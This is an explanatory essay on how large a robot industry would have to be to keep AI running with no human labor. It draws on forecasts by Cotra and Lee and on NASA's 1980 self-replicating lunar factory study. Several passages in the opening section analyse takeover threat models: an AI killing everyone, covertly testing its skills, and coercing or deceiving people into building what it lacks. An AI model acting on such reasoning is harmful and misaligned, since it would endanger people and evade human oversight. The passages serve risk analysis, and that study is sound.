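# The smallest robot industry that could sustain an AI without human labor

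## The question and what has to be replaced

An AI system runs on chips in data centers, and the chips draw power from generating plants and wear out within years. People operate, repair and replace nearly all of that equipment. The minimum base is the smallest set of mines, plants, machines, robots and computers that could maintain and reproduce itself with no human labor. Estimates range from about 100 tons of machinery to nearly a whole modern economy. Space engineers have worked on the problem for decades, because a factory on the Moon that could build more factories there would save the cost of launching each one. People who study the risks of advanced AI took up the problem more recently and for a different reason.

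Suppose every human died tomorrow. What would stop first, and what would machines have to do to keep AI running and growing?

Electricity would probably stop first. In Laughing Squid's *When Would the Last Light Source Would Go Out*, the science popularizers Randall Munroe and Henry Reich explain that the major grids would go down fairly quickly, while off-grid sources would last longer. Data centers have backup diesel generators, which can run for up to 96 hours on fuel stored on site, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*. After that, a typical data center would have no power for its many chips, even though they still worked.

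### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation organization METR, named the thought experiment a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*. Such a population includes AI systems and the chips, robots and industry that support them, and if all humans died at once, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely." She offered it as a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence", a term people apply to very different machines.

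Ability alone does not meet this definition. Cotra gives the example of an AI that could in principle build and maintain a power plant by operating robots, but people still do the physical work because nobody has handed it over. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build and deploy the robots before the grid failed, though she allows that it might find some inventive way around the problem. So the answer depends on what equipment is already in place, and where, when the humans disappear.

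Cotra counts this dependence on deployment as an advantage. She expects AI companies, chip plants and their equipment suppliers to automate as fast as they can once AI can do the work, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagrees with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation between the two. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first robot that can do what a human body does and a world with 100 million or more of them. Their forecasts for self-sufficiency differ accordingly. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty years.

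The milestone matters for the risk of human extinction because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also cut off its own power and spare parts. Cotra writes that such systems would be "taking themselves down with us." AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes the same argument at more length. It considers the possibility that an AI could learn to run its whole supply chain after killing everyone, but argues that an AI with long-term goals would be risking them on skills it had never tested. Testing them first would be hard to hide, since semiconductor manufacturing is much easier to detect than deceptive thinking. Coercing the people who have the skills would require cooperation from specialists scattered across the world. An AI with no long-term goals might not care whether it survived, but it would also have less reason to seize power.

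A reader who commented on the post agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but objected that the post did little to estimate how many, because it left out obvious ways to reduce each obstacle. This objection seems right. The post's argument shows that an AI needs some industry before it can safely do without people, but not whether it needs the complete industry on the first day or only enough to build the rest before its existing hardware fails.

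Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, reached a related conclusion when his team studied how an AI could kill every human by nuclear war, disease or climate change. His article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) lists four things the AI would need, including the ability to operate without human support. He argues that survivors would remain after society began to collapse, so the AI would have to keep functioning to reach them.

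AI could be dangerous before it becomes self-sufficient. Cotra points out that AI systems might coerce or deceive some people into building what they lack, or might take control of the world while still relying on human labor. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are.

### From the running model down to the mines

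A running model is a very large set of numbers held in the memory of specialized chips, which do arithmetic on those numbers. The chips sit in servers, and cables and switches connect the servers so that thousands of chips can work together. The building that houses them has cooling equipment, transformers and a connection to a power supply. The power supply needs power plants, power lines and crews to repair both.

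The supply chain behind the chips depends on a few firms at some stages. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) traces it through chip architecture, design software, manufacturing equipment, materials, fabrication, high-bandwidth memory, packaging and server assembly, and stresses that no stage can substitute for another. The Dutch firm ASML holds a unique position in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns onto silicon. The Taiwanese firm TSMC is central to fabricating and packaging advanced chips, and a small group of Korean and American firms supplies the memory. A robotic industry would have to reproduce what each of these firms does, or find a cruder method that still yields a usable chip.

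Lithography machines, turbines, pumps and robots are made of parts that other machines cut, cast and grind. These machine tools, such as lathes and mills, are themselves made with machine tools. They work on steel, copper, aluminum, glass and plastics, which come from smelters, refineries and chemical plants. The supply chain starts at mines, including the few that yield quartz pure enough for semiconductor work.

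Globaia's online atlas of AI's physical supply chain lists 109 stages in ten layers, with 213 dependencies among them. A single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply at 32 of these stages. The total depends on the level of detail chosen, and many stages could be split further into separate products with separate suppliers.

The chain is also circular. The robots that dig the quartz contain chips, and the trucks that carry it need tires, which need rubber and a tire plant. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, told them she could not see how to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Much of the disagreement about the minimum base concerns how far a designer could shorten these loops by using fewer materials, simpler machines and less variety than the present economy does.

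### Staying on, holding steady and growing

People who say AI could "survive" without humans may have any of three standards in mind, and these standards require industries of very different sizes.

The least demanding goal is to stay switched on for some years. This takes power and a stock of working hardware, but no factories. Microsoft has done part of this. In 2018 its Project Natick team sank a sealed steel container with 864 servers to the seafloor off Scotland's Orkney Islands to find out whether undersea data centers were practical, and left it there for two years with nobody inside. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. The team's leading explanation was the dry nitrogen in the container and the absence of people to jostle the components. When a server failed, the operators just took it offline.

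That is decent evidence that computers can run for years without a repair crew, and Microsoft hoped later versions might last up to ten years. But the container held standard servers and drew only 240 kilowatts, far less than a large AI data center. Its power came from the Orkney grid, which people maintained throughout. Microsoft also planned to haul the container up every five years or so and fill it with new computers, so unattended operation only delayed the need for a chip industry.

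Holding a constant size indefinitely is a much harder standard to meet, because everything eventually wears out, including the machines that make the replacements. AI Impacts gives the lifetime of a graphics processor, the kind of chip most AI runs on, as about five to seven years. At that rate, an AI population has to replace between a seventh and a fifth of its chips each year to stay the same size. It must also replace its turbines, furnaces and robots, though more slowly. A warehouse of spares would only postpone the problem, because any finite stock eventually runs out.

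The third standard, used in Cotra's definition, is growth. She notes that AI systems could begin growing without new hardware by compressing themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once they could compress no further, they would need more quartz, wafers, buildings and power. If they grew by many orders of magnitude, they would also face material shortages, heat and pollution from their own industry, and rare shocks such as geomagnetic storms.

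Industrial requirements rise most between the first standard and the second. A system that can only stay switched on may contain no factories, and its survival for five or even ten years would be little evidence that it could last for fifty. A system that can replace every one of its parts already contains every kind of factory it needs. To grow, it has to build equipment faster than its existing equipment decays, and find the ore and energy to do so. That may be difficult, but at least at first it requires more of the same machines and few new kinds.

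### Tons, robots and people

Writers measure the size of such an industry in three units. Space engineers use tons of equipment, since they must pay to launch each ton. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon and letting it grow from local materials. Writers on robots and labor count robots, and Cotra and Lee talk of millions of them for an AI civilization of reasonable size. The third unit is the number of humans that AI still needs, which Cotra guesses is currently tens of millions.

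The figures describe different things, so one can't be directly converted into the other. If each robot weighed 70 kilograms, a million of them would weigh 70,000 tons, or 700 times the lunar seed, not counting furnaces or other equipment. Both figures could still be right, because the 100 tons is a starting package that is supposed to expand, whereas the millions of robots are the standing workforce of an industry that already supports a large AI population.

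There is also a tradeoff between robots and tons of equipment. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks if someone rebuilt the world's machines with bigger knobs, which would require more equipment but less sophisticated robots. If robots broke down every week, the industry would need more of them, and more repair shops, to do the same work.

The number of humans still needed falls to zero when the minimum base is in place, so it measures how far AI is from independence, not how large the independent industry would be. It also does not fall in proportion to the share of work that machines take over. Lee attributes this to geography. A robot may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but if the last 1% needs a person, someone has to be at that mine, and the same holds for telephone poles and crawl spaces everywhere else. He and Cotra discussed a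 society in which an AI directs unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Cotra asked whether a thousand people might be enough, and Lee thought it would take tens of millions.

For some purposes, though, the number of humans needed is the more useful measure. Cotra argues that it matters a great deal whether AI needs a million people or a thousand, because a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could do the work if only a thousand were needed. She would like someone to map the whole production stack, task by task, and track the number over time.

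### Von Neumann's machine and its free parts

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the first serious account of how a machine could reproduce itself, in lectures in 1948 and 1949. One of the plausible-sounding arguments against this at the time was that the machine would need a complete description of itself. Since the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

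*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes von Neumann's self-replicating machine as having four components: a constructor that builds whatever a set of blueprints specifies, a copier that duplicates blueprints, a controller that runs the constructor and copier in turn, and blueprints for the other three. The machine uses the blueprints first as instructions and then as data to copy, so they don't have to include a description of themselves, which would lead to an infinite regress. Biologists later found that living cells use DNA in the same two ways.

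In the physical version, the kinematic model, the machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It reads an instruction from a memory tape, catches a part and tests whether it is the right one by how it responds. A girder carries no signal, while an artificial muscle contracts when stimulated. The machine throws back wrong parts until it finds the right one, which it joins to the growing copy. When the copy is complete, the parent copies its own tape onto the offspring's blank tape and switches the offspring on. Freitas and Merkle report that as few as eight types of part might be enough, although the total number of parts could run into the hundreds of thousands or millions. Von Neumann set aside the question of energy supply. He died in 1957, and nobody ever built the machine or designed it in full.

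The model answers the logical question but barely addresses the industrial one, because the sea supplies finished parts. Freitas and Gilbreath use the example of a robot that is complete except for a fuse to show how much manufacturing this can hide. A second robot inserts the fuse and has, in a sense, made a copy of itself. A robot that slid finished servers into racks would reproduce an AI in much the same sense, but it would still depend on TSMC, ASML and the mines to produce those servers.

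Engineers call the missing property closure, meaning the degree to which a system can supply everything needed to build and run a copy of itself. There are several ways to calculate it. The fuse-inserting robot has hardly any closure, while a system with full closure would start from ore and sunlight. Most practical designs need a few "vitamin parts", components that the system cannot make and must get from outside, as an animal gets vitamins from its food. These parts are typically light and complex, and computer chips are the usual example. A factory on the Moon could reasonably import its chips from Earth. If no people were left on Earth to make them, an AI would have to rely on a stockpile until it ran out, or have an industry that could also make chips.

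## How closure is defined and calculated

The 1980 NASA study that Freitas and Gilbreath edited gave engineers a way to calculate closure, and Freitas and Merkle still used its terms in 2004. The basic test is whether the factory could make every one of its own parts, down to the screws. If even one part has to come from elsewhere, the factory can't fully reproduce itself.

### Matter, energy and information

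A system has matter closure if it can handle materials in every way needed to build itself, from digging ore to fitting the last part. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do this work. It has information closure if it can direct and control all of the work.

Information closure is easy to overlook. Bradley (1980), in *First Attempt To Define A Self-Replicating System*, an appendix to the NASA study, recalls an adviser to the agency who argued that "a lathe can produce a lathe, properly operated" and asked why nobody programmed one to do so. Proper operation is the difficulty, because even if a lathe could cut every part of another lathe, someone would have to choose the metal, clamp it, change the cutting tools, measure the results and bolt the parts together. Freitas and Gilbreath treat outside supervision as a gap in information closure, so a lunar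 factory that people steered from Earth could make all its own parts and still be only partly self-replicating.

Freitas and Merkle argue that full information closure is possible because tens of thousands of kinds of computer virus already copy themselves with nobody in control. This seems weak evidence that a program could direct industrial plant such as a steel mill. A virus directs only its own copying, and it runs on computers that people built and power, which are its equivalent of von Neumann's sea of free parts.

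A fully closed factory still takes in ore and sunlight, but it collects and manages these inputs itself. A factory that took in nothing would violate the laws of thermodynamics.

### Every part, enough of them, and fast enough

A factory has qualitative closure if it can make every kind of item it needs, quantitative closure if it can make enough of each, and throughput closure if it can make them fast enough. Suppose a factory contains 12,000 bearings and has a machine that makes bearings. If its supply of chromium runs out after 9,000, it lacks quantitative closure. If there is enough chromium but the machine makes only 4,000 bearings a year, a full copy of the factory takes at least three years. If half the bearings in use also wear out every year, the machine can't make replacements fast enough.

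Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a study of space settlements from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives a formula for this. Without imports, the following has to hold for every essential class of equipment:

Q ≥ (δ + γ) × K

K is the stock of that class, δ is the fraction that wears out beyond repair each year, γ is the yearly growth rate, and Q is the yearly output. An AI population that runs on a million chips, each lasting five years, needs 200,000 new chips a year to stay the same size and 300,000 to grow by 10% a year. If only 150,000 were made each year, the population would shrink until it had 750,000 chips, when output would match wear.

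Machines that make machines have no such floor, because their output falls as their number falls. Turyshev gives the growth rate of a self-building plant as β × u − δ, where u is how much new plant each unit of existing plant can build in a year, β is the share of that output reinvested in growth and replacement, and δ is the fraction of the plant lost to wear each year. A plant that can build half its own weight in a year, reinvests 60% of that output and loses 10% of its weight to wear grows by 20% a year. If wear exceeded 30%, the plant would shrink to nothing.

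Estimates of throughput can be far off. Turyshev recalculated the output of a published design for a 7.7-ton starter set of space machinery. With the original figures, the set would make 24.5 tons of parts a year, matching its own weight in about four months. If the 3D printers run at a fifth of the original speed, solar power is available 40% of the time instead of 70%, and a fifth of the parts fail inspection, output falls to 2.2 tons a year, and the set takes almost three and a half years to match its own weight.

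### When the list of parts ends

A factory needs machines to make its parts. Those machines contain parts of their own, which may need yet more machines. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, this process stops if making each part adds, on average, less than one new part to the list of parts needed. If the average is one or more, the list grows forever and closure is impossible.

They guessed that their lunar factory would contain perhaps a thousand kinds of part, which is a convenient place to start. Let r be the average number of new part types that each type on the list adds. With r at 0.5, the first 1,000 types add 500, those add 250, those add 125, and so on. The total is a geometric series:

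N = 1,000 / (1 − r)

The formula gives 2,000 types when r is 0.5, 10,000 when r is 0.9 and 100,000 when r is 0.99, so the total is very sensitive to r when r is near one. If 100 parts require 90 new ones, the expected list is a tenth as long as if they require 99. Freitas and Gilbreath do not estimate r for any real factory, and without it the formula can't give the size of the minimum base.

A designer can lower r by using standard parts and versatile machines. A new press adds little to the list if its motors, bearings and bolts are the same as those in existing machines. The NASA team chose four basic fabrication processes for its lunar factory, out of roughly 300 in common use. In practice r would also fall as the list grew, because more of the parts in each new machine would already be on it.

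*Self-replicating systems*, a NASA technical memorandum (von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980), argues that the list of machines needed to make other machines must end. Taking apart every machine in existence would yield a finite number of parts, many of them identical. Making them would take a finite number of operations, fewer than the number of parts, since some machines can make more than one kind of part. A finite number of machines could therefore make them all. The same reasoning applies to materials and the processes that refine them.

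The argument shows that the set is finite, but not that it is small. Its only limit is the parts list of every machine that now exists, and it would hold equally well for a base with 2,000 types of part or 200 million. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro give no smaller bound. Freitas and Gilbreath repeat the argument, but also write that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown."

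### Filling the gaps one at a time

Freitas and Gilbreath propose an iterative procedure for finding a closed design. The designer starts with a draft factory and asks whether it can assemble all its machines and subassemblies, make their parts, extract the materials and mine the minerals. The designer also asks whether the factory can transport, inspect, store, repair, control and power everything in it. The designer asks each question separately for kind, quantity and speed.

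If the factory can't make something, or can't make enough of it, the designer adds machines. If it is too slow, the designer allows more time or changes the design. The designer then asks the same questions about every added machine, because it may contain a part that nothing else in the factory can make. Once no gaps remain, a second round of the procedure removes capacity the factory doesn't need.

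Freitas and Merkle compare this to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters. Whenever the writer corrects one number, the new number word changes the counts of several other letters. Freitas and Gilbreath thought their procedure would work in theory but would be cumbersome.

The NASA team did work through the list for chemistry, and boron shows how one small requirement leads to others. The factory's chips need traces of boron, at most 4 kilograms for a 100-ton factory. Extracting the boron takes sodium carbonate, sulfuric acid and magnesium, and purifying it for electronics takes chlorine, because fluorine won't work as a substitute. The chlorine comes from a phosphate mineral that the factory treats with more sulfuric acid. Chemical plants on Earth usually make this acid with a platinum or vanadium catalyst, but both metals are rare on the Moon. The team substituted iron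 oxide or a ceramic, which the factory could already make, so the catalyst added nothing new to the list. The final list had 18 elements, 12 minerals and 11 other process chemicals.

The team did not do the same for parts because it judged that a complete inventory would take tens of thousands of hours even for the simplest system. Instead, it took a general list of machine parts, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes, and argued that its casting and machining equipment could make each class. This makes parts closure plausible, but the team acknowledged that it had not demonstrated it rigorously.

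### How much rock a kilogram of machinery takes

Even if a factory can extract every element it needs, it may have to dig up an impractical amount of rock to get enough of the rare ones. The NASA study measures this with the extraction ratio, the kilograms of raw material that the factory must process per kilogram of finished machinery. For a single element,

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the finished machinery by mass, I is its share of the raw material, and E is the fraction of it that the refinery recovers.

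*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) estimates O by assuming that a factory would contain 84 elements in roughly the proportions that US industry consumed from 1972 to 1976, excluding some bulk materials such as sand and gypsum. Copper makes up 1.38% of this mix, and lunar soil contains 14.4 parts per million of copper. With the 93% recovery that the NASA team assumed for every element, R is 0.0138 / (0.93 × 0.0000144), or about 1,030. The factory would therefore have to process more than a ton of soil to get the copper in one kilogram of machinery. For a factory on Earth using ore that is 0.5% copper, R would be 0.0138 / (0.93 × 0.005), or about 3.

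The ratio for a whole factory depends on how it refines its materials. If it extracts every element from the same soil in turn, it needs only enough soil for the scarcest one, so the total is the largest single ratio. If it processes fresh material for each element, the total is the sum of all the ratios. The NASA team assumed the first method. An industry on Earth would be closer to the second, since copper, iron and quartz usually come from different mines. It would handle much less rock but need more kinds of mine.

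Freitas and Zachary (1981) report results for three possible mixes of elements. The second, "demandite", represents the average nonfuel material that the United States consumed in 1968. The third is the team's direct estimate for its own factory.

| Mix | Elements | R for full closure | Lunar soil per 100 tons of machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry | 84 | 2,984 | 298,400 tons |
| Demandite | 28 | 1,631 | 163,100 tons |
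| Lunar factory | 18 | 45 | 4,500 tons |

All three mixes pass 90% closure at a ratio of only 2 to 14. Most of the digging is for the last few percent.

Iodine sets the ratio of 2,984, because it makes up almost six parts per million of the US mix but only two parts per billion of lunar soil. The ratio is about 2,920 for bromine, 1,850 for antimony and 1,170 for lead. Leaving out iodine, bromine and antimony, which together make up about 0.05% of the machinery, would therefore cut the digging by more than half. The ratios for trace elements also depend heavily on the assumed recovery rate of 93%, which seems optimistic for something so dilute. If the refinery recovered 10% of the iodine, the ratio would be almost 28,000.

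More digging also slows growth. Freitas and Gilbreath estimate that a lunar factory able to produce all 84 elements would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, and that dropping the exotic elements could speed up copying by as much as a thousand times. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) applies the same principle to a more recent lunar design, which favors common rock-forming minerals and uses as little exotic material as possible.

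Limiting a factory to a few elements creates problems that R does not measure. The 18 elements do not include copper, for example, so the NASA team planned to cut wire from thin sheets of aluminum. The supply of an element can also be barely sufficient. At the ratio of 40 that the team used for its detailed estimates, the soil for a 100-ton factory yields about 200 kilograms of hydrogen. The planned reagents would tie up 95% of this, leaving 5% to cover spills and leaks. The team's possible remedies included digging more soil, accepting slower replication and importing some hydrogen from Earth.

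The extraction ratio is probably less of a constraint for an industry on Earth, where ores are hundreds of times richer in elements like copper. The number of different parts and processes would matter more, and R does not measure that number.

### What 90% closure leaves out

Freitas and Gilbreath use the term "Tukey ratio" for the share of a system's inputs, by mass, that comes from outside. A fully closed system has a Tukey ratio of zero. Several earlier studies of space manufacturing concluded that 90–96% closure was attainable, or a Tukey ratio of 4–10%. Measuring closure by mass makes sense for a factory in space because launch costs depend on mass. At 96% closure, one kilogram has to be launched for every 25 the factory needs.

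Closure by mass is a poor measure of independence because it counts every kilogram equally. In the calculation above, closure is the sum of the amounts of each element that the factory obtains. If R is high enough for an element, the factory gets that element's full share, O. Otherwise it gets O multiplied by the actual R and divided by the R that the element requires. At an R of 14, the 84-element mix is about 90% closed, mainly because the factory has all the iron, oxygen and aluminum it needs. But it has only 14/1,030, or 1.4%, of the copper it needs and 0.5% of the iodine. A factory that needed copper for its motors would stop despite its high closure.

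A factory can depend on imported parts even when they make up a tiny share of its inputs. Suppose it uses 100 tons of inputs a year and imports only 100 kilograms of them, all chips. Its Tukey ratio is 0.1%, yet if the imports ended, its controllers would fail one by one until the factory stopped. Turyshev therefore applies the replacement condition to each essential class separately, so that a surplus of steel can't make up for a shortage of electronics.

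A stockpile of S usable units covers a shortfall of D units a year for S/D years. An industry that needs 200,000 new chips a year, makes 150,000 and has 500,000 in storage can continue for ten years at its present size.

### The argument from existing factories

The most common argument that full closure is possible is that industry already has it. Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman, an earlier writer on self-replicating factories, who calls the factories of the United States "an existence proof". He reasons that together they must be able to make more factories, because the existing ones had to come from somewhere.

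Freitas and Merkle also cite Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in iron ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and produced finished cars. They credit it with nearly 100% closure in making automobiles. That figure covers only the cars, and to reproduce itself the complex would also have had to make blast furnaces, presses and a railroad.

Friedman's argument seems right for matter closure if the boundary is wide enough. The United States now relies on ASML for lithography machines and on TSMC for advanced chips, so the argument applies to something closer to the whole world economy.

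Critics objected that such an economy includes people and would soon end if they did not reproduce. Freitas and Merkle reply that if medicine eliminated aging, people who never had children could run the factories indefinitely. They also argue that an economy that produces all its own structure counts as self-replicating, whether humans or computers control it.

Neither reply helps an AI whose operators are all dead. The first still requires workers, even if they are ageless. The second defines closure in a way that lets people supply the control, which is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether machinery can be used to make more of the same machinery. In a working economy, people provide much of the information closure, and they provide some of the matter closure when they fit a hose or clear a jam by hand.

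Freitas and Gilbreath describe an industrialized nation as a "symbiotic" organism of humans and machines. In their account, the final step toward fully autonomous replication is to replace the remaining managers with computers and give the remaining physical tasks to robots. The industry's parts list could then omit the farms, houses and hospitals that its workers need, but it would have to add robots and every machine needed to make them.

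## The view that a seed of about 100 tons would do

A factory that only has to copy itself can leave out most of what a modern economy makes. It needs no consumer goods and few kinds of material. It can use processes that would be too slow for a firm with competitors to stay in business. If it doubles every year or two, it doesn't have to start large. The best-known design of this kind is the lunar factory from the 1980 NASA summer study.

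Bradley, in his appendix to Freitas and Gilbreath's report, describes a company on Earth that came fairly close. The Sprout-Waldron Company in Muncy, Pennsylvania, made farm and paper-making machinery. It had a machine shop, a foundry, a woodworking shop, a design office and a toolroom that maintained its lathes and milling machines. Bradley thought the whole complex could duplicate itself with human help, except possibly the foundry, and that robots built mostly on site might replace the humans. He even imagined a "one-machine shop", a single tool that could turn, mill and drill. But the shop would still need steel stock, abrasives, power and the robots' computer chips from outside. His example suggests that a few kinds of machine tool might be enough, but we can learn little from it about the mines, mills and chip plants needed to supply them.

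### Who ran the study and why

NASA came to the subject through worries about its own technology. In the late 1970s, a study group under the astronomer Carl Sagan concluded that the agency was 5 to 15 years behind the leading edge in computer science. In June 1979 the NASA Advisory Council held a workshop at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to look for bolder ideas. Freitas and Merkle recount that one working group there considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. An ordinary factory, starting from a 100-ton payload, would need 6,000 years to do this, while a factory that copied itself would need less than 20.

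NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, spent most of the workshop with this group. That September he told an audience in San Francisco that 100 tons of machinery on the Moon could reproduce for 20 years and grow into an industry able to make 20 billion pounds of aluminum a year. He thought engineers could develop the machines in about a decade.

The summer study ran for ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara and cost less than $1 million. Its leaders had informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating systems, which they considered too controversial. Frosch visited in the third week and insisted that someone work on them. Four participants (Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen) then left another team to form their own. These four therefore did most of the work on the lunar factory in about seven weeks, although three had already published on the subject.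 NASA published their chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), two years later. By then Frosch had left NASA, and its new leadership had chosen not to fund the plan.

### How the factory would work

The seed would land on ground that an orbiter had already mapped. Robots would leave the landing pod, put up a temporary solar array and set out three radio beacons, the first in a network that would let each mobile robot find its position to within a centimeter. The team chose beacons largely to avoid relying on machine vision, which was poor in 1980.

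Two mining robots, modified front loaders of 2.2 tons each, would level the site. Five paving robots would follow, using mirrors 5.4 meters wide to focus sunlight on the soil and melt it into basalt slabs, each a meter square and 3 centimeters thick. Each robot would make about six slabs a day, so the five would take a year to pave a circle 120 meters across. Meanwhile, other robots would move the main computer to the center of the platform and unpack the rest of the factory around it.

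Once the factory was running, the mining robots would dig about 4,000 tons of soil a year from a ring-shaped pit around it. They would empty their loads into hoppers that held a week's supply and carry slag back to fill the pit. In the chemical processing sector, an electric field would sort powdered soil into separate minerals. Hydrofluoric acid and other reagents would then extract the metals and other elements.

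The fabrication sector would cast most of the parts. A robot would make the molds, furnaces would fill them with molten basalt, iron or aluminum, and lasers would finish any part that needed a close fit. A separate plant would make electronics. Assembly robots would take the parts from a warehouse, put them together and inspect them. Mobile robots would install new machines at the edge of the platform or use the parts for repairs. A canopy of solar cells, 3 to 4 meters above the ground, would supply the power. The central computer would schedule all this through smaller computers in each sector.

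Freitas and Gilbreath give these estimates for a seed that makes 100 tons of its own components a year:

| Subsystem | Mass (tons) | Power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | 1.0 | not given |
| Paving robots | 12.0 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380–11,000 |
| Fabrication | 0.1–20.4 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly, warehouse, transport and repair | 6.1–7.2 | 56–76 |
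| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Solar canopy | 22.0 | none |
| Total | 63.1–145.6 | 470–11,500 |

The team used a nominal power requirement of 1.7 megawatts. Chemical processing takes at least 80% of the power and accounts for about three-quarters of the uncertainty in mass. The low total also can't include a chip plant, because it includes only 137 kilograms for all fabrication. The team listed electronics alone at 3 tons, and Freitas and Merkle give 7 tons for the chip-making facility.

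A rough check on the canopy supports the nominal power figure but not the high one. At noon, about 16 megawatts of sunlight would fall on a circular canopy 120 meters across. Cells with 15% efficiency, which the team assumed elsewhere in the chapter, would turn that into 2.4 megawatts. To produce 11.5 megawatts, the canopy would need almost five times the area, and at the same weight per square meter it would weigh more than 100 tons by itself. If the chemistry needed that much power, the whole seed could not weigh as little as 100 tons, or even 146.

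### Growth by doubling

In the team's growth table, each "working year" takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle through the two-week lunar night. The first working year goes to setting up. If every factory then builds one copy of itself per working year, the time needed to reach N factories is

T = 1 + log₂ N

and N passes 1,000 after eleven working years. Freitas and Merkle describe this as thousandfold growth after ten years of replication, by which time the factory would be generating about 2 gigawatts. By the calendar, it would take twenty years plus two for setup.

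The factories could multiply faster if they cooperated. Two could build a third in half a working year, three could build a fourth in a third of a working year, and so on, so their number would multiply by about 2.7 each working year instead of 2. By the tenth working year, about 12,000 factories would be making 1.2 million tons a year. By the eighteenth, they would be making nearly 4 billion tons a year, which the team took to be roughly the industrial output of all humanity.

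Much of a small seed's appeal comes from this arithmetic. With simple doubling, a seed one-tenth the size reaches the same output only a little over three doublings later, so its exact mass hardly matters as long as it is complete. But the delay may matter more to an AI than to NASA. If graphics processors last five to seven years, as AI Impacts estimates, an AI relying on such a seed would lose most of its original chips long before the twentieth year. It would need a large stock of spares, or a seed that could make usable replacements early on.

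### Designing out the rare elements

The NASA team aimed for full closure in materials, parts and energy, whereas earlier studies of space manufacturing had planned to import vitamin parts. Freitas and Merkle note that the team did not necessarily aim for full closure in information.

The team reached this goal for materials, on paper, by designing the factory around its list of 18 elements. The list leaves out copper, nickel, zinc, tin, lead and tungsten.

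Basalt replaced many of the missing materials. The factory would stand on it, cast parts from it, spin it into insulation for wire, and weave it into tires for the robots. The team found cast basalt comparable to cast iron in mechanical properties, and stronger than aluminum or copper in compression and shear. But it is about fifteen times weaker in tension than in compression, so the factory would use iron for bolts and similar parts. A magnet can pull some of that iron straight out of lunar soil.

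Freitas and Gilbreath were careful not to overstate what the list established. A rigorous demonstration would need the mass of every element in every machine, and the team had no such inventory. For example, the mining and paving robots carry fuel cells, and fuel cells of that period usually depended on platinum or nickel, neither of which is on the list. A designer could probably replace the fuel cells, but a factory with thousands of kinds of parts could have many similar gaps, and a list of materials doesn't reveal them.

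### Where the 100 tons came from

The team assumed a mass of 100 tons first and estimated the subsystems afterward. The reasons Freitas and Gilbreath give include that 100 tons was, very roughly, what four Apollo missions could have landed on the Moon, and that Frosch and others had already used the number in public. The team also thought a definite mass would make an unfamiliar idea easier to grasp. These were sensible reasons for a planning exercise, but they have no bearing on how small a self-sufficient factory could be.

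The team's point about scaling is more relevant. It wrote that a design can shrink in proportion until some component can't get any smaller, after which engineers may have to rethink the whole factory. Many subsystems seemed to be near that point at 100 tons, including the acid-leaching plant. David Criswell, who studied the processing of lunar materials, put the smallest practical plant at about 1 ton, and the design had two of 1.25 tons each. This is some evidence that a factory using these processes could not be much lighter. It is weaker evidence that 100 tons is enough, because a single component that turned out to need at least 20 tons could push the total above 100.

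The subsystem estimates mainly test how fast the factory could copy itself, not whether it needs to weigh 100 tons. The team assumed a 100-ton factory, then estimated that the equipment needed to make 100 tons of components a year would weigh 63 to 146 tons. It concluded that feasibility had been "at least tentatively demonstrated." At 63 tons, the factory would make its own weight in about seven and a half months of work, and at 146 tons in about a year and a half. If every subsystem scaled in proportion, a 10-ton or a 1,000-ton factory would pass the same test, since its equipment and its output would change by the same factor. Only the limits to scaling can set a minimum size, and the team had investigated few of them.

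The remaining reason was that 100 tons fitted earlier estimates. The lower ones came from workshops held between 1978 and 1980 by the Space Studies Institute, which the physicist Gerard O'Neill had founded to continue his research on industry and settlements in space. A 1977 proposal had called for 25 people to set up a lunar supply base of just under 1,000 tons. According to Freitas and Merkle, the workshops arrived at 15 to 107 tons, with a doubling time of 90 days, by relying more on automation and having factories make much of their own equipment.

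Those factories were designed to be only partly self-replicating. O'Neill still argued in 1990 that full self-replication was not cost-effective, because vitamin parts are cheap to launch. He proposed a starting set of less than 50 tons that would copy only its heavy, repetitive parts. The workshop participants also expected that people on Earth would control many of the jobs by radio and that repairs would need a person on site.

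The higher estimate came from Freitas's design for a self-reproducing interstellar probe. On reaching another star, the probe would use a seed to build a factory, and the factory would build more probes. Freitas and Gilbreath give the seed's mass as 433 tons. The seed had to be fully closed because nobody could send it spare parts. It also differed from the lunar factory in having 84 elements instead of 18 and a replication time of 500 years instead of one.

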